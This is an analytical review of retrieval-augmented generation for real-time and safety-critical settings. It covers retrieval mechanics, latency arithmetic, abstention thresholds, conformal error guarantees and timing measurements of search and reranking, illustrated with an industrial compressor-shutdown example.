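# Retrieval-augmented generation in real-time and safety-critical use: latency, complexity and hallucination

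## How retrieval-augmented generation works, and what real-time and safety-critical use demand

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Before the model answers, a search program searches a chosen collection of documents for passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, the text the model works from. These passages are called the context. Answering from training alone is called closed-book answering.

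Engineers have begun to try RAG in settings where a bad answer can injure someone, such as aircraft maintenance and ship machinery. In some of these settings, a late answer is as bad as a wrong one. Whether RAG suits them depends largely on how it produces an answer.

### One question on its way through the system

Suppose a technician standing at the third of four similar compressors in a plant types, "How do I shut down compressor 3?" The plant's manuals run to thousands of pages, and most of the work of searching them happened before she typed anything.

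Software has already cut the manuals into chunks, passages short enough that several fit into one prompt. In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) built such a system over the shipbuilder Fincantieri's manuals and tried chunks of 400, 800 and 1,000 characters. A badly placed cut can leave steps 1 to 6 of the shutdown in one chunk and step 7, with its warning about residual pressure, in the next. In *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this trouble by storing each page of the maintenance manual for the Cessna 172, a light aircraft, as a single image, which kept diagrams and tables beside their text.

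An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The technician's question goes through the same treatment. The search program compares the question's vector *q* with each chunk's vector *d*, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The program returns the *k* chunks with the highest values. The Fincantieri system returns four chunks, and the Cessna system returns five pages. For very large collections, the program usually uses an approximate search, which is faster but occasionally misses a close match.

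Closeness in meaning is a poor guide when documents resemble each other. The shutdown procedures for compressors 2 and 3 may differ in little more than a valve number, and their vectors will then be nearly identical. Rossi and colleagues met this problem in the ship manuals, where the same symptom, such as a leak, appears under several different faults. A search for the four nearest chunks also returns four chunks even if the collection contains nothing relevant. If nobody loaded the page on compressor 3, the technician's question still retrieves four passages, perhaps about compressor 2. A designer can set a minimum score, but a passage about the wrong compressor may well score above it.

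Some systems then add reranking, in which a second model takes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the passages by relevance. This model can detect the difference between a 2 and a 3 that the vectors did not represent clearly, but the technician has to wait for it to run.

The program then assembles the prompt from standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the question. The instructions are typically to answer only from the passages and to say so when they don't contain the answer. Nothing in the system enforces these instructions, so the model may fail to follow them.

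In the first of two phases, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token, a word or piece of a word. The delay between sending the question and receiving that token is the time to first token. Retrieved text lengthens the prompt and therefore prefill, partly because doubling the number of tokens requires about four times as much work for attention, the operation that relates the tokens to one another. In *SIFT*, Sanovar and Taneja (2026) found that attention took 11% of prefill time in the model MiniMax M2.5 with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and 63% with 127,000. The effect is hardly noticeable in a small system that retrieves four chunks of 1,000 characters each, or about 1,000 tokens in total, but it is noticeable in one that adds whole chapters to the prompt.

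In the decode phase, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so a long procedure takes longer than a short one. The time to the full answer matters more to the technician than the time to the first token, because the warning about residual pressure may come in the last line.

The process described so far is single-shot retrieval, which runs one search before the answer. If the shutdown page refers to a valve diagram in another manual, one search may not find both. In iterative retrieval, the model can request further searches based on earlier results. In *SoK*, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) attribute the shift towards such designs to the rigidity of single-shot systems, which cannot pause to request missing information and tend to hallucinate when the context is insufficient. Each extra round adds the time of another search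 and another model run.

### Where the method came from, and what else one could do

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and joined a search component to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Their system worked out an answer's probability under each retrieved passage and weighted it by how relevant the passage seemed. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and passages *z*:

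*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over the top *k* passages

Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the language model together, while keeping the document vectors fixed. Many present systems skip the joint training and paste passages into the prompt of a finished model. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) surveys this training-free kind. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues' system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best closed-book model in their comparison, which had 11 billion parameters. Models have changed too much since then for the size of that gap to be meaningful today, but the reasons for using retrieval have held up better.

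The simplest reason to use retrieval is that the model has never seen the plant's manuals, which are private or newer than its training data. Retrieval also makes updates easier. When the manufacturer changes the shutdown procedure, the plant can replace the affected chunks without changing the model. Lewis and colleagues demonstrated this by swapping their whole document collection. Retrieval also lets the technician look at the page an answer came from. Rossi and colleagues think a system should always return its sources with the answer so that operators can check the answer against them.

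One alternative to retrieval is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the manuals. This removes the search but requires more training with every revision. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) proposes a newer variant that trains a separate memory on text a system retrieved earlier, to save the storage and running costs of live retrieval. Putting the whole manual in the prompt also avoids the search, but it makes prefill longer, and models often overlook material in the middle of long inputs, as Mishra and colleagues note. A fixed checklist on the machine uses no model, is available immediately and cannot contain a hallucinated step, but it covers only the cases its writer foresaw.

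Shutdown checklists deserve more credit than they usually get in papers about language models. OSHA (2019), the US workplace safety regulator, requires employers to have a program and use procedures for attaching locks or tags to the devices that cut off a machine's energy. Somebody in the plant should therefore have already written down much of the answer. RAG can help find it and help with questions that the card on the machine doesn't cover.

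### Wrong answers, unsupported answers and no answer

A hallucination is a wrong or invented answer that the model states as fact. If the manual calls for a ten-minute wait while the pressure falls and the model writes two minutes, it has hallucinated. An ungrounded answer is one that the retrieved documents do not support, though it may still be true. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of these correct answers may have come from clues in the passages and others from training.

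An answer can also be grounded in the retrieved documents and still be false. If the search returns a superseded edition of the manual, the model can reproduce it exactly and mislead the technician. For this reason, Gan and colleagues distinguish faithfulness (agreement with the retrieved documents) from correctness (agreement with a reference answer), and a system can score well on one while failing on the other.

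Abstention means declining to answer because the information is missing. A system should abstain when the context is insufficient, meaning it holds too little for a definitive answer, even if it looks relevant. But a system that always abstains is safe but useless, so coverage, the share of questions it answers, should be reported with selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. A system that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 of those right has a coverage of 60% and a selective accuracy of 90%. When the system abstains, the technician must search the manual by hand with less time left.

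### Deadlines

A deadline is the moment after which an answer has lost its value or does harm. A late answer is a failure under a hard deadline, however good its content, but only worth less under a soft one. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) formalizes this distinction. A job that arrives at time *a* with an allowance *D* meets its deadline if it finishes by *a* + *D*. The hard requirement is that every job of every task the system has accepted meets its deadline. Soft jobs are measured by a hit ratio, the share that finish in time.

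*SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (2026) sets two time budgets for robots that navigate by language model, and the same robot can face both. The budget is half a second for reactions where a delay reduces the safety margin, and one second for a more tolerant mode in which late actions are still useful.

When a system has a hard deadline, its tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests (such as the slowest 1%), matters more than its average delay. Language model services have a pronounced tail. *LatencyPrism* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor them, notes that delays fluctuate significantly in systems spread over many machines. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a speed benchmark for computers in vehicles, scores safety-critical driving tasks by the delay that 99.9% of requests stay within. For a language model, it uses 90% instead because it does not class the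 model's task as safety-critical.

*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026), an experiment with language models that instruct a driver, ran each model 300 times per prompt and used the longest delay as its deadline. This is a sensible way to choose a number, but a later run could still take longer. The deadline is also based on the model's speed rather than on how soon the driver needs the instruction.

### Advice and control

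A system can advise the technician by showing her a procedure, or control the equipment by closing the valves itself. She may catch a mistake in the advice, for example by noticing that compressor 3 has no valve with the number on her screen, but a control signal takes effect before anyone checks it.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), places AI systems on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 1 systems assist a person's decisions, level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and level 3 systems may operate in real time with little or no human intervention. EASA also suggests that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but adds that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

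A deadline can make that human check ineffective. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In an example from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance on the exemption, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it still oversees one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. According to *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, the agency holds that software for time-critical decisions might not leave the clinician enough time for such a review, though it has not settled which decisions are time-critical. The same reasoning applies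 in the plant, where a technician with ten seconds to act will probably do what the screen tells her, which has much the same effect as letting the software control the equipment.

### Real-time and safety-critical are separate properties

A use is real-time if its answers have a deadline, and safety-critical if a wrong, missing or late output can injure people or cause serious damage. Anti-lock brakes are both. Controlling a mobile phone network is ordinarily only real-time, because a missed deadline usually just means poor service. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) gives one class of control loops a time limit of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, which language models struggle to meet. Aircraft maintenance is safety-critical but mostly has no hard deadline. The Cessna system of Ha and colleagues takes about 17 seconds to answer, and a mechanic in a hangar can wait that long,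 even under schedule pressure. Looking up a compressor's year of purchase for an annual report is neither real-time nor safety-critical.

The technician's question can fall under more than one of these headings. The answer has to be right in either case, but it can take a minute if she is planning next week's maintenance and has to be quick if the compressor is overheating in front of her. She may type the same words both times, so the system cannot determine from them how urgent the question is.

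### Three questions for the evidence

The first check is whether the retrieved text contains the answer. When questions used the wording of the ship manuals, Rossi and colleagues found the correct chunk among the four retrieved 41% of the time, but only 19% of the time when they replaced the technical terms with looser synonyms. Ha and colleagues report finding the correct page among five 93% of the time. Their task was easier in at least one respect, because they searched a single 961-page manual, while Rossi and colleagues searched more than 100 manuals. Ha and colleagues also stored whole pages. Neither study's results can be assumed to hold at another plant without a new test.

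To see whether a model could work out undocumented procedures, Rossi and colleagues removed the correct procedure from the collection, left in the description of the symptoms, and checked their best model's answers by hand. Between 52% and 72% of the answers were wrong, depending on how they asked the question. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters. The researchers counted a good guess as a success, but someone working on a pressurized compressor would rather the model decline to answer than guess when the procedure is missing.

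The three models in that study took 3.6 to 12.2 seconds on average to answer, and the most accurate was the slowest. That is quick compared with searching a hundred manuals, but far too slow to operate a brake. Whether it is fast enough for the technician depends on how long compressor 3 can safely keep running.

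## What can be calculated: deadlines, costly errors and rare failures

Before anyone builds a system for compressor 3, arithmetic can show that some designs cannot meet their deadline and that some safety claims could not follow from the tests behind them, however well those tests went. The calculations need measured times and judgments about how serious each error would be.

### A formula for the waiting time

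Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FARSIQA*, describe a question-answering system for Persian Islamic texts that can search up to three times before it answers. They fitted an equation for the total time to the system's operating logs:

*t* = *m* · *N* + *h* · *C* + *R*

Here *N* is the number of tokens the models read and write, *C* is the number of calls to a model, and *R* is a fixed time for retrieval and coordination. The fit gave *m* = 1.866 milliseconds per token, *h* = 0.5 seconds of overhead per call and *R* = 1 second per question. At the average load of about 10,900 tokens and 5.6 calls, the total is 24 seconds. Most of that time goes on the models' work with the retrieved text, with model computation taking about 84% of the total, call overhead 12% and retrieval 4%.

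Suppose the technician's question needs one call with 1,500 tokens, covering four retrieved chunks, the instructions, the question and a short answer. The equation gives 2.8 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 4.3 seconds. A more careful design might make four calls, one each to rewrite the question, filter the chunks, check whether they are sufficient and write the answer. If each call handles 1,500 tokens, the total is 11.2 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 14.2 seconds. The additional tokens account for 8.4 of the extra 9.9 seconds.

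A designer can also work backwards from the deadline. A ten-second deadline with one call leaves time for about 4,500 tokens. The one-second budget of the tolerant robot in the previous section leaves time for none, because retrieval and the overhead of a single call already take 1.5 seconds. A local model and a local search index would reduce both delays, so this calculation rules out only systems with similar overheads.

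The constants may be unreliable. Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli call their per-token time hardware-agnostic, but a faster chip takes less time per token. The value of *m* also averages over prefill and decode in a workload that was 90% input tokens, so it will be too low for a system that writes long procedures. Because tokens and calls rise together, the fit can't fully separate their effects, and the paper gives ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 seconds for *h* and 0.5 to 1.5 for *R*. The results table lists 22.1 seconds for the full system, but that is only the *m* · *N* term, and the whole equation gives 26.2. The table also implies the same time per token for a version using only a small model and one using only a large model, which would be odd if someone had timed them separately. The equation is good enough for rough estimates, but a particular system needs measurements of each stage.

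### How slow stages add up

The equation also describes an average, and a hard deadline depends on the slowest requests. Suppose an answer has to pass through *n* stages in sequence, such as embedding, search, reranking, prefill and decode. Each is slow 1% of the time, where slow means late enough to miss the deadline by itself. If the stages are independent, all of them are on time with probability 0.99^*n*, so the probability that at least one is slow is

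1 − 0.99^*n*

If each stage is independently slow 1% of the time, the chance that at least one is slow is 4.9% for five stages and 9.6% for ten. To bring ten stages back to 1% overall, each one can be slow only about 0.1% of the time. Running several searches in parallel shortens the typical wait, but the program still has to wait for the slowest search, so the chance of a delay rises with the number of searches in the same way.

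In real systems, stages often share a server or a network, so they are slow at the same time. This reduces the number of late answers but makes their delays longer. For example, if five stages are each slow for 1% of 100,000 questions, there are 5,000 slowdowns in total. These affect about 4,900 questions if the stages are independent, but only 1,000 if the stages are always slow together. Each of those 1,000 answers is delayed at all five stages and will be very late.

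Slow answers will tend to arrive when they do the most harm, because many people ask questions at once during a fire or a power failure. Each stage may be slow only 1% of the time on average over a year, even if an overload raises that to 20% for an hour. If the stages are otherwise independent, at least one of five will be slow 67% of the time during that hour.

### When to answer and when to decline

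An answer that arrives in time may still be wrong, so a system also needs a rule for when to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives such a rule from how exams are marked. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help the score. The researchers examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They point out that retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search finds nothing conclusive.

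Their remedy is to charge for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong one cost *k*, and abstention score 0. If the answer is correct with probability *p*, its expected score is

*p* − *k* · (1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). At that threshold, answering and abstaining are equally good. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses *k* = 4 in its test of commercial products, which gives a threshold of 0.80. With *k* = 99, the threshold is 0.99.

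Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to base the penalty in a general test on real harm, since the harm depends on the application and the users. The people running a plant know both, so they can at least try to base the penalty on harm. They will probably need more than one value, because a wrong waiting time before someone opens a pressurized valve is far worse than a wrong page number. Abstaining also delays the technician. If the penalty for that delay is *a*, the threshold falls to (*k* − *a*)/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 4 and *a* = 1, the system should answer when it is at least 60% likely to be right.

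The rule also assumes that someone knows *p*, and a model's own confidence is a poor substitute. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) ran six open models on eight datasets. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, but their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and they were most overconfident where they were most often wrong. A system that compares a model's confidence with a threshold of 0.80 will answer many questions it should decline.

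The similarity score from the search is another possible signal. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested such a score on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They measured how reliably it ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.97 when the unanswerable questions were outside the document collection, but only 0.68 when the collection covered the topic and lacked the answer. A question about compressor 3 is of the harder kind if the collection has a page on compressor 2 but none on compressor 3.

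### Accuracy against punctuality

Assigning penalties to wrong and late answers makes it possible to compare a more accurate answer with a faster one. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose closed-book answers are correct 80% of the time and always meet the deadline. Retrieval raises accuracy to 95%, but some answers arrive late. A wrong answer and a late one each carry a penalty of 4.

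The closed-book system has an expected score of 0.80 − 4 · 0.20 = 0, no better than saying nothing. An on-time answer with retrieval is worth 0.95 − 4 · 0.05 = 0.75. If retrieval meets the deadline with probability *q*, its expected score is

0.75 · *q* − 4 · (1 − *q*)

which is positive when *q* is above 4/4.75, or about 84%. Below that, the technician is better off without retrieval, even though every answer that does arrive is more likely to be right.

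The result depends heavily on the cost of lateness. If all the other figures stay the same, the required punctuality changes as follows:

| Cost of a late answer | Retrieval pays if it is on time more than |
|---|---|
| 0 (worthless but harmless) | 0% of the time |
| 1 | 57% |
| 4 (as bad as a wrong answer) | 84% |
| 20 | 96% |
| 99 | 99.2% |

If a system has five independent stages and each is slow 1% of the time, 95.1% of answers arrive on time. That is enough to justify retrieval if the penalty for a late answer is 4, but not if it is 20. In the overload described earlier, only 33% of answers arrive on time, and retrieval is the worse choice in every row of the table except the first.

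When a late answer carries the same penalty as a wrong one, *k* does not affect which of the two systems scores higher. Retrieval does better if 0.95 · *q* is greater than 0.80, meaning that it gives more answers that are both correct and on time. The less accuracy it adds, the more often it must meet the deadline. If it raised accuracy only from 80% to 82%, it would have to meet the deadline about 98% of the time. But *k* still affects whether a system should answer at all. At *k* = 99, even an on-time answer with 95% accuracy has an expected score of −4, so a system that cannot distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones should not answer.

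A designer can avoid part of the trade-off by preparing a fallback and showing it if retrieval has not finished by the deadline. If the fallback is a closed-book answer worth 0, retrieval is worthwhile at any positive *q*, provided that preparing both answers does not slow either down. The fallback could also be the card on the machine.

### What a certified error rate guarantees

The calculations so far assumed that the accuracy was known to be 95%. In practice, someone estimates it from a sample of graded questions, called the calibration set. Conformal methods use such a sample to put a limit on future errors, without assuming anything about how the model works.

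The standard theorem appears in *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries. The system has an adjustable setting, such as the confidence below which it withholds a statement, and a stricter setting never increases the loss, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad an output is. The designer grades *n* calibration cases and chooses the least strict setting for which

(sum of the losses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

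where *α* is the target. The extra 1 stands for a next case that goes as badly as possible. The expected loss on that case is then at most *α*. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the losses may add up to 9. Even if they add up to 0, the left side is 1/1,000, so no sample of that size can certify a lower rate.

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, apply a related method to retrieval. For a given configuration, such as a certain number of retrieved examples, they calculate an upper limit on the average risk that holds with a chosen confidence, 90% in their experiments. Their limits came close to the risks observed on test data. However, the limit applies to whatever measure of risk the designer chose, which in these experiments was a lack of overlap in wording between the output and a reference text. If the manual reads "wait ten minutes before opening the valve" and the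 model writes "wait two minutes before opening the valve", six of the seven words match, so this dangerous error would count as a risk of only 0.14.

Conformal filtering uses a loss closer to what the technician cares about. A program splits the answer into separate claims, scores each against the retrieved text and deletes those below a threshold. With probability at least 1 − *α*, every remaining claim is guaranteed to be true. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that strict targets often left little or nothing of the answer, and an empty answer counts as factual. Partial deletion may be worse for a shutdown procedure, because removing the step about residual pressure makes the procedure unsafe even if every remaining claim is true.

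These guarantees are also averages over all questions. Suppose 2% of a plant's questions concern emergencies, and the system answers all of those wrongly but only 3% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 4.9%, which meets a 5% target.

They also require the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that it could equally well have been one of them. Emergencies are likely to break this condition, because a plant collects most of its calibration questions on ordinary days, while people under pressure ask about rarer faults and use different words.

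Kang and colleagues extend their limit to such shifts, but the size of the shift must be known beforehand. They measure it by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the share of emergencies in the plant above rises from 2% to 8% and nothing else changes, the distance is about 0.1. For an observed error rate of 5%, their formula then gives a limit of 13%, even with unlimited calibration data. At a distance of 0.2, which corresponds to 17% emergencies, the limit is 24%. If every question is an emergency, the distance is about 0.93 and the formula gives no useful limit. It is also hard to see how the plant could know the distance in advance.

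Tests confirm this problem. Chen and colleagues calibrated their filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from a smaller model. The share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, with a large drop on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. Kotte applied thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another. In 14 of 16 combinations where the models' basic error rate exceeded the target, the error rate among the answers given did too. A method that continually adjusted the threshold did no better on these transfers, but it helped when the change was gradual.

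A system can always satisfy an error limit by declining more questions. If its basic error rate is *μ*, Kotte shows that it has to abstain on at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of them when each answer is simply right or wrong. To bring the 95% accurate system down to 1% error, it must decline at least 4% of questions, and the 80% accurate one must decline at least 19%. These are minimums for a system that picks out its wrong answers perfectly. With an ordinary confidence score, it would have to decline more.

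A system can hold a valid certificate while refusing to answer nearly every question, so Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, also require a minimum coverage, the share of questions answered. Their method either certifies both the error rate and the coverage or issues no certificate. The mix of questions may change, but the chance of error on any given question must stay the same, and no kind of question may become more common by more than a fixed factor. A kind of emergency absent from the calibration data breaks the second condition. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued 583 certificates when given the exact change in the mix and 8 when it had to estimate the change, and none of them was false. When the method was calibrated on questions about Wikipedia articles and then applied to questions about news stories, it issued no certificate, and a similar refusal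 would leave the plant without one when it needed it.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

For the rarest failures, the number of tests matters more than the method. If a system fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

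The 3 in this calculation, known as the rule of three, comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Kang and colleagues' formula gives the same result when the observed risk is zero and the confidence is 95%.

A system could answer 100 questions without a dangerous error and still have a true dangerous-error rate of 3%. To show that fewer than 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the plant needs about 30,000 trials without a dangerous error. At two minutes each, an expert would spend 1,000 hours grading them. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. A new model or a substantial change to the manuals can make these results irrelevant, because the trials tested a different system.

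Repeating a question doesn't create an independent trial. Do Rosario and colleagues asked 18 questions with no answer in the documents three times each, for 54 trials. Passing all 54 would have implied a failure rate below 5.4% if the trials were independent. If repeats of a question always give the same result, there are effectively only 18 trials, and the limit rises to 15%. The test questions also have to resemble those asked in actual use. Results from thirty thousand routine maintenance questions are weak evidence of how a system will perform during a fire, for the same reason that a conformal guarantee does not carry over from one setting to the other.

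Testing whether answers arrive on time takes much less work, because it only requires a clock, but the same rule applies. The driving coach's deadline is based on 300 runs per prompt. Even if those runs were independent and conditions never changed, about 1% of later answers could still be late.

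## Timing measurements of retrieval pipelines

In the logs of the Persian question-answering system, retrieval and coordination took only 4% of the waiting time. In other systems, most of the delay comes from the language model, the search or the reranker, depending on the study. A plant that wants faster answers about compressor 3 has to find out which component causes most of the delay in its own system, because a faster search hardly helps if prefill takes most of the time.

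### Waiting for the model

*RAGMark* (2026) presents a framework that times each stage separately and tests it on two A100 data-center GPUs. Embedding a general-knowledge question and searching 9.2 million Wikipedia passages took less than 35 milliseconds, even when the search returned ten passages. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then took 322 milliseconds to produce the first token and another 204 to finish a short answer. Without retrieval, the same model took 64 and 84 milliseconds. Retrieval raised the total from about 0.15 to 0.56 seconds. Embedding and search account for less than a tenth of this increase, and the rest comes from the extra text in the prompt.

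Prefill takes a larger share of the total time when prompts are longer. *CACHE-CRAFT* (Agarwal, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2025) studied two commercial systems whose prompts averaged about 30,000 tokens and answers about 600. One answers questions about business software from its manuals, much as the plant's system would, and the other helps people search large knowledge bases. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four A100s, prefill took 55% of the time for the first system and 76% for the second, compared with 22% for ordinary chatbot conversations.

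Some working systems have shorter prompts. *RAGPulse* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a record of 7,106 requests, sampled from one week of a university question service with more than 40,000 users. Inputs clustered around 3,500 tokens and outputs around 500, or about 7 input tokens for each output token. The ratio in the commercial systems was 50, so decode probably takes a larger share of the time in the university service, though the record contains no delay measurements to confirm this. In requests of under 2,000 tokens, standing instructions made up more than 70% of the input, and a designer could shorten them without changing the retrieval.

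Longer answers also take longer to generate. *RAGMark* includes a test with two rounds of retrieval, the first prompting for an expanded answer and the second for a short fact. With ten passages, decoding took 867 milliseconds in the first round and 102 in the second, while the time to first token hardly changed. Most general-knowledge questions have answers of a few words, but a shutdown procedure is much longer, so the technician would wait longer than these tests suggest.

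### Waiting for the search

The search in those tests was fast partly because the index, the searchable store of vectors, fit in GPU memory. *TELERAG* (Lin, Kamahori et al., 2025) used a 61 GB index of Wikipedia passages and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which together needed 77 GB of GPU memory. That fits on an H100, a data-center GPU with 80 GB, but not on a desktop GPU with 24 GB.

Their index groups similar vectors into 4,096 clusters and searches only the 256 nearest to the question. Searching it on the H100 GPU took 10.5% of the total time, averaged over six pipeline designs that handled one question at a time. When the researchers kept the index in main memory and searched it with the CPU, the share rose to 41%. Searching on the GPU was about six times as fast and produced the whole answer 1.5 times as fast.

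A CPU can also be faster than a GPU. In *RAGMark*, a single search of a compressed, clustered index took about 1.1 milliseconds on a CPU and 3.9 on a GPU, because the search was too small to make up for the overhead of using the GPU. A plant with a few thousand pages of manuals has a far smaller index than any of those tested, so search speed is unlikely to be its main problem unless it runs the system on a very small device.

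*EdgeRAG* (Seemakhupt, Liu and Khan, 2024) tested retrieval on a Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory and an SD card for storage. Three of the six document collections had indexes of 8.3 to 18.5 GB, too large to fit in memory, so the device had to keep loading and unloading parts of the index and sometimes the language model. On the smallest of these three, the slowest 5% of searches with an ordinary clustered index took more than 64 times as long as the median search.

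Their remedy keeps only the cluster centers in memory. When a question points to a cluster, the device recalculates the vectors of its passages, which for small clusters is faster than reading them from storage. It keeps vectors only for the largest clusters, which would take too long to recalculate, and for some recently used ones. Recalculation cut the 95th-percentile search time, which 95% of searches stay within, by a factor of more than four. Storing the vectors of the large clusters halved the remaining time. The paper's introduction reports an average improvement of 1.8 times in the time to first token, while its conclusion reports 1.22 times for retrieval, so the average gain is less certain than the improvement in the slowest searches. Scores for retrieval and answer quality stayed within 5% of those from an exhaustive search.

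### Waiting for the reranker

Reranking can take longer than the rest of the pipeline combined. In *Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing*, Dhasade, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) sent each question to several sources and reranked 50 passages from each. On general-knowledge questions with ten sources built from Wikipedia, reranking took 6.27 seconds, or 63% of the total time. On a different set of questions with thirteen sources, it took 14.49 seconds.

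Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, describe a system that searches 500,000 segments of Swiss newspapers printed between 1762 and 2001. It reranks only 50 passages for each question, but BGE, a strong and widely used reranker, took more than 2.5 seconds on average. The researchers therefore deployed a lighter reranker that took slightly over one second.

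Dividing these times by the number of passages shows how much the cost varies:

| System | Passages reranked | Reranking time | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RAGMark*, small reranker | 10 | 0.024 s | 2.4 ms |
| Konstantinidis and colleagues, lighter reranker | 50 | just over 1 s | about 20 ms |
| Konstantinidis and colleagues, BGE | 50 | over 2.5 s | over 50 ms |
| Dhasade and colleagues, ten sources | 500 | 6.27 s | 12.5 ms |
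| Dhasade and colleagues, thirteen sources | 650 | 14.49 s | 22 ms |

The table explains why one study finds reranking negligible and another finds it dominant. The largest workload had 65 times as many passages as the smallest, and each passage took about nine times as long to rerank. The last column can't be used to compare the rerankers' speed, because the passages differ in length and neither the archive study nor the study of many sources states which hardware ran the reranker.

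### Many questions at once

Most of these timings come from systems that were processing no other requests. Dhasade and colleagues, for example, sent each question only after the previous answer had arrived. Suppose a system takes 4.75 seconds per answer and handles one question at a time. If ten technicians ask questions at once during an alarm, the last waits 47.5 seconds.

Servers shorten such queues by processing questions in batches, which can move the bottleneck. When Lin and colleagues processed four questions together, CPU search took 60.5% of the time instead of 41%, because search time grew in proportion to the number of questions while the model's time grew more slowly. Long prompts can instead make prefill the bottleneck. Agarwal and colleagues measured up to 76 seconds of prefill for a batch of eight 32,000-token prompts, with the 70-billion-parameter model on four A100s.

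A realistic load test therefore needs realistic arrival times. In the university record, requests peak during working hours, and many requests that arrive close together use the same documents. Wang and colleagues provide software that replays the record at its original speed or faster. *RAGPerf* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing framework that can also add, change and delete documents while questions arrive, as would happen if the plant loaded a revised manual during a shift. Neither tool can supply a record of the plant's own emergencies, and a week of questions about university policy contains nothing like the burst that follows a pressure alarm.

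### Putting less text in the prompt

Retrieving fewer passages is often the easiest way to save time. In *RAGMark*, answer quality no longer improved consistently beyond three passages, while the time to first token kept growing. *RAGMark* measured quality with ROUGE, which counts the wording an answer shares with a reference answer.

A reranker can make a system faster by discarding passages before the model processes them. In the same tests, reranking ten passages and keeping only the best few took 24 milliseconds but cut the time to first token from 322 to 165 milliseconds and decoding time from 204 to 128. Total time fell by about 0.2 seconds, and the ROUGE score changed by less than 0.02.

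Compression deletes individual words that another model rates as unimportant. Combined with reranking, it reduced the time to first token to 108 milliseconds and decode time to 111 milliseconds. Since the compressor took 58 milliseconds, the total was only about 16 milliseconds shorter than with reranking alone. For compression without reranking, the paper reports a time to first token of 108 milliseconds in one place and 179 in another. For maintenance manuals, the small gain hardly seems worth the risk that the compressor deletes a "not" or a valve number, an error that would barely change the ROUGE score.

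A system with many sources can also skip some of them. Dhasade and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the question which sources would contain useful passages. It chose about two of the ten Wikipedia sources on average, which reduced reranking time from 6.27 to 1.21 seconds and total time from about 10 to 4.75 seconds. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 76.1%. Accuracy without retrieval was 73.4%, so skipping sources lost about a quarter of what retrieval had added. Choosing the same number of sources at random gave 71.7%, which is worse than not retrieving.

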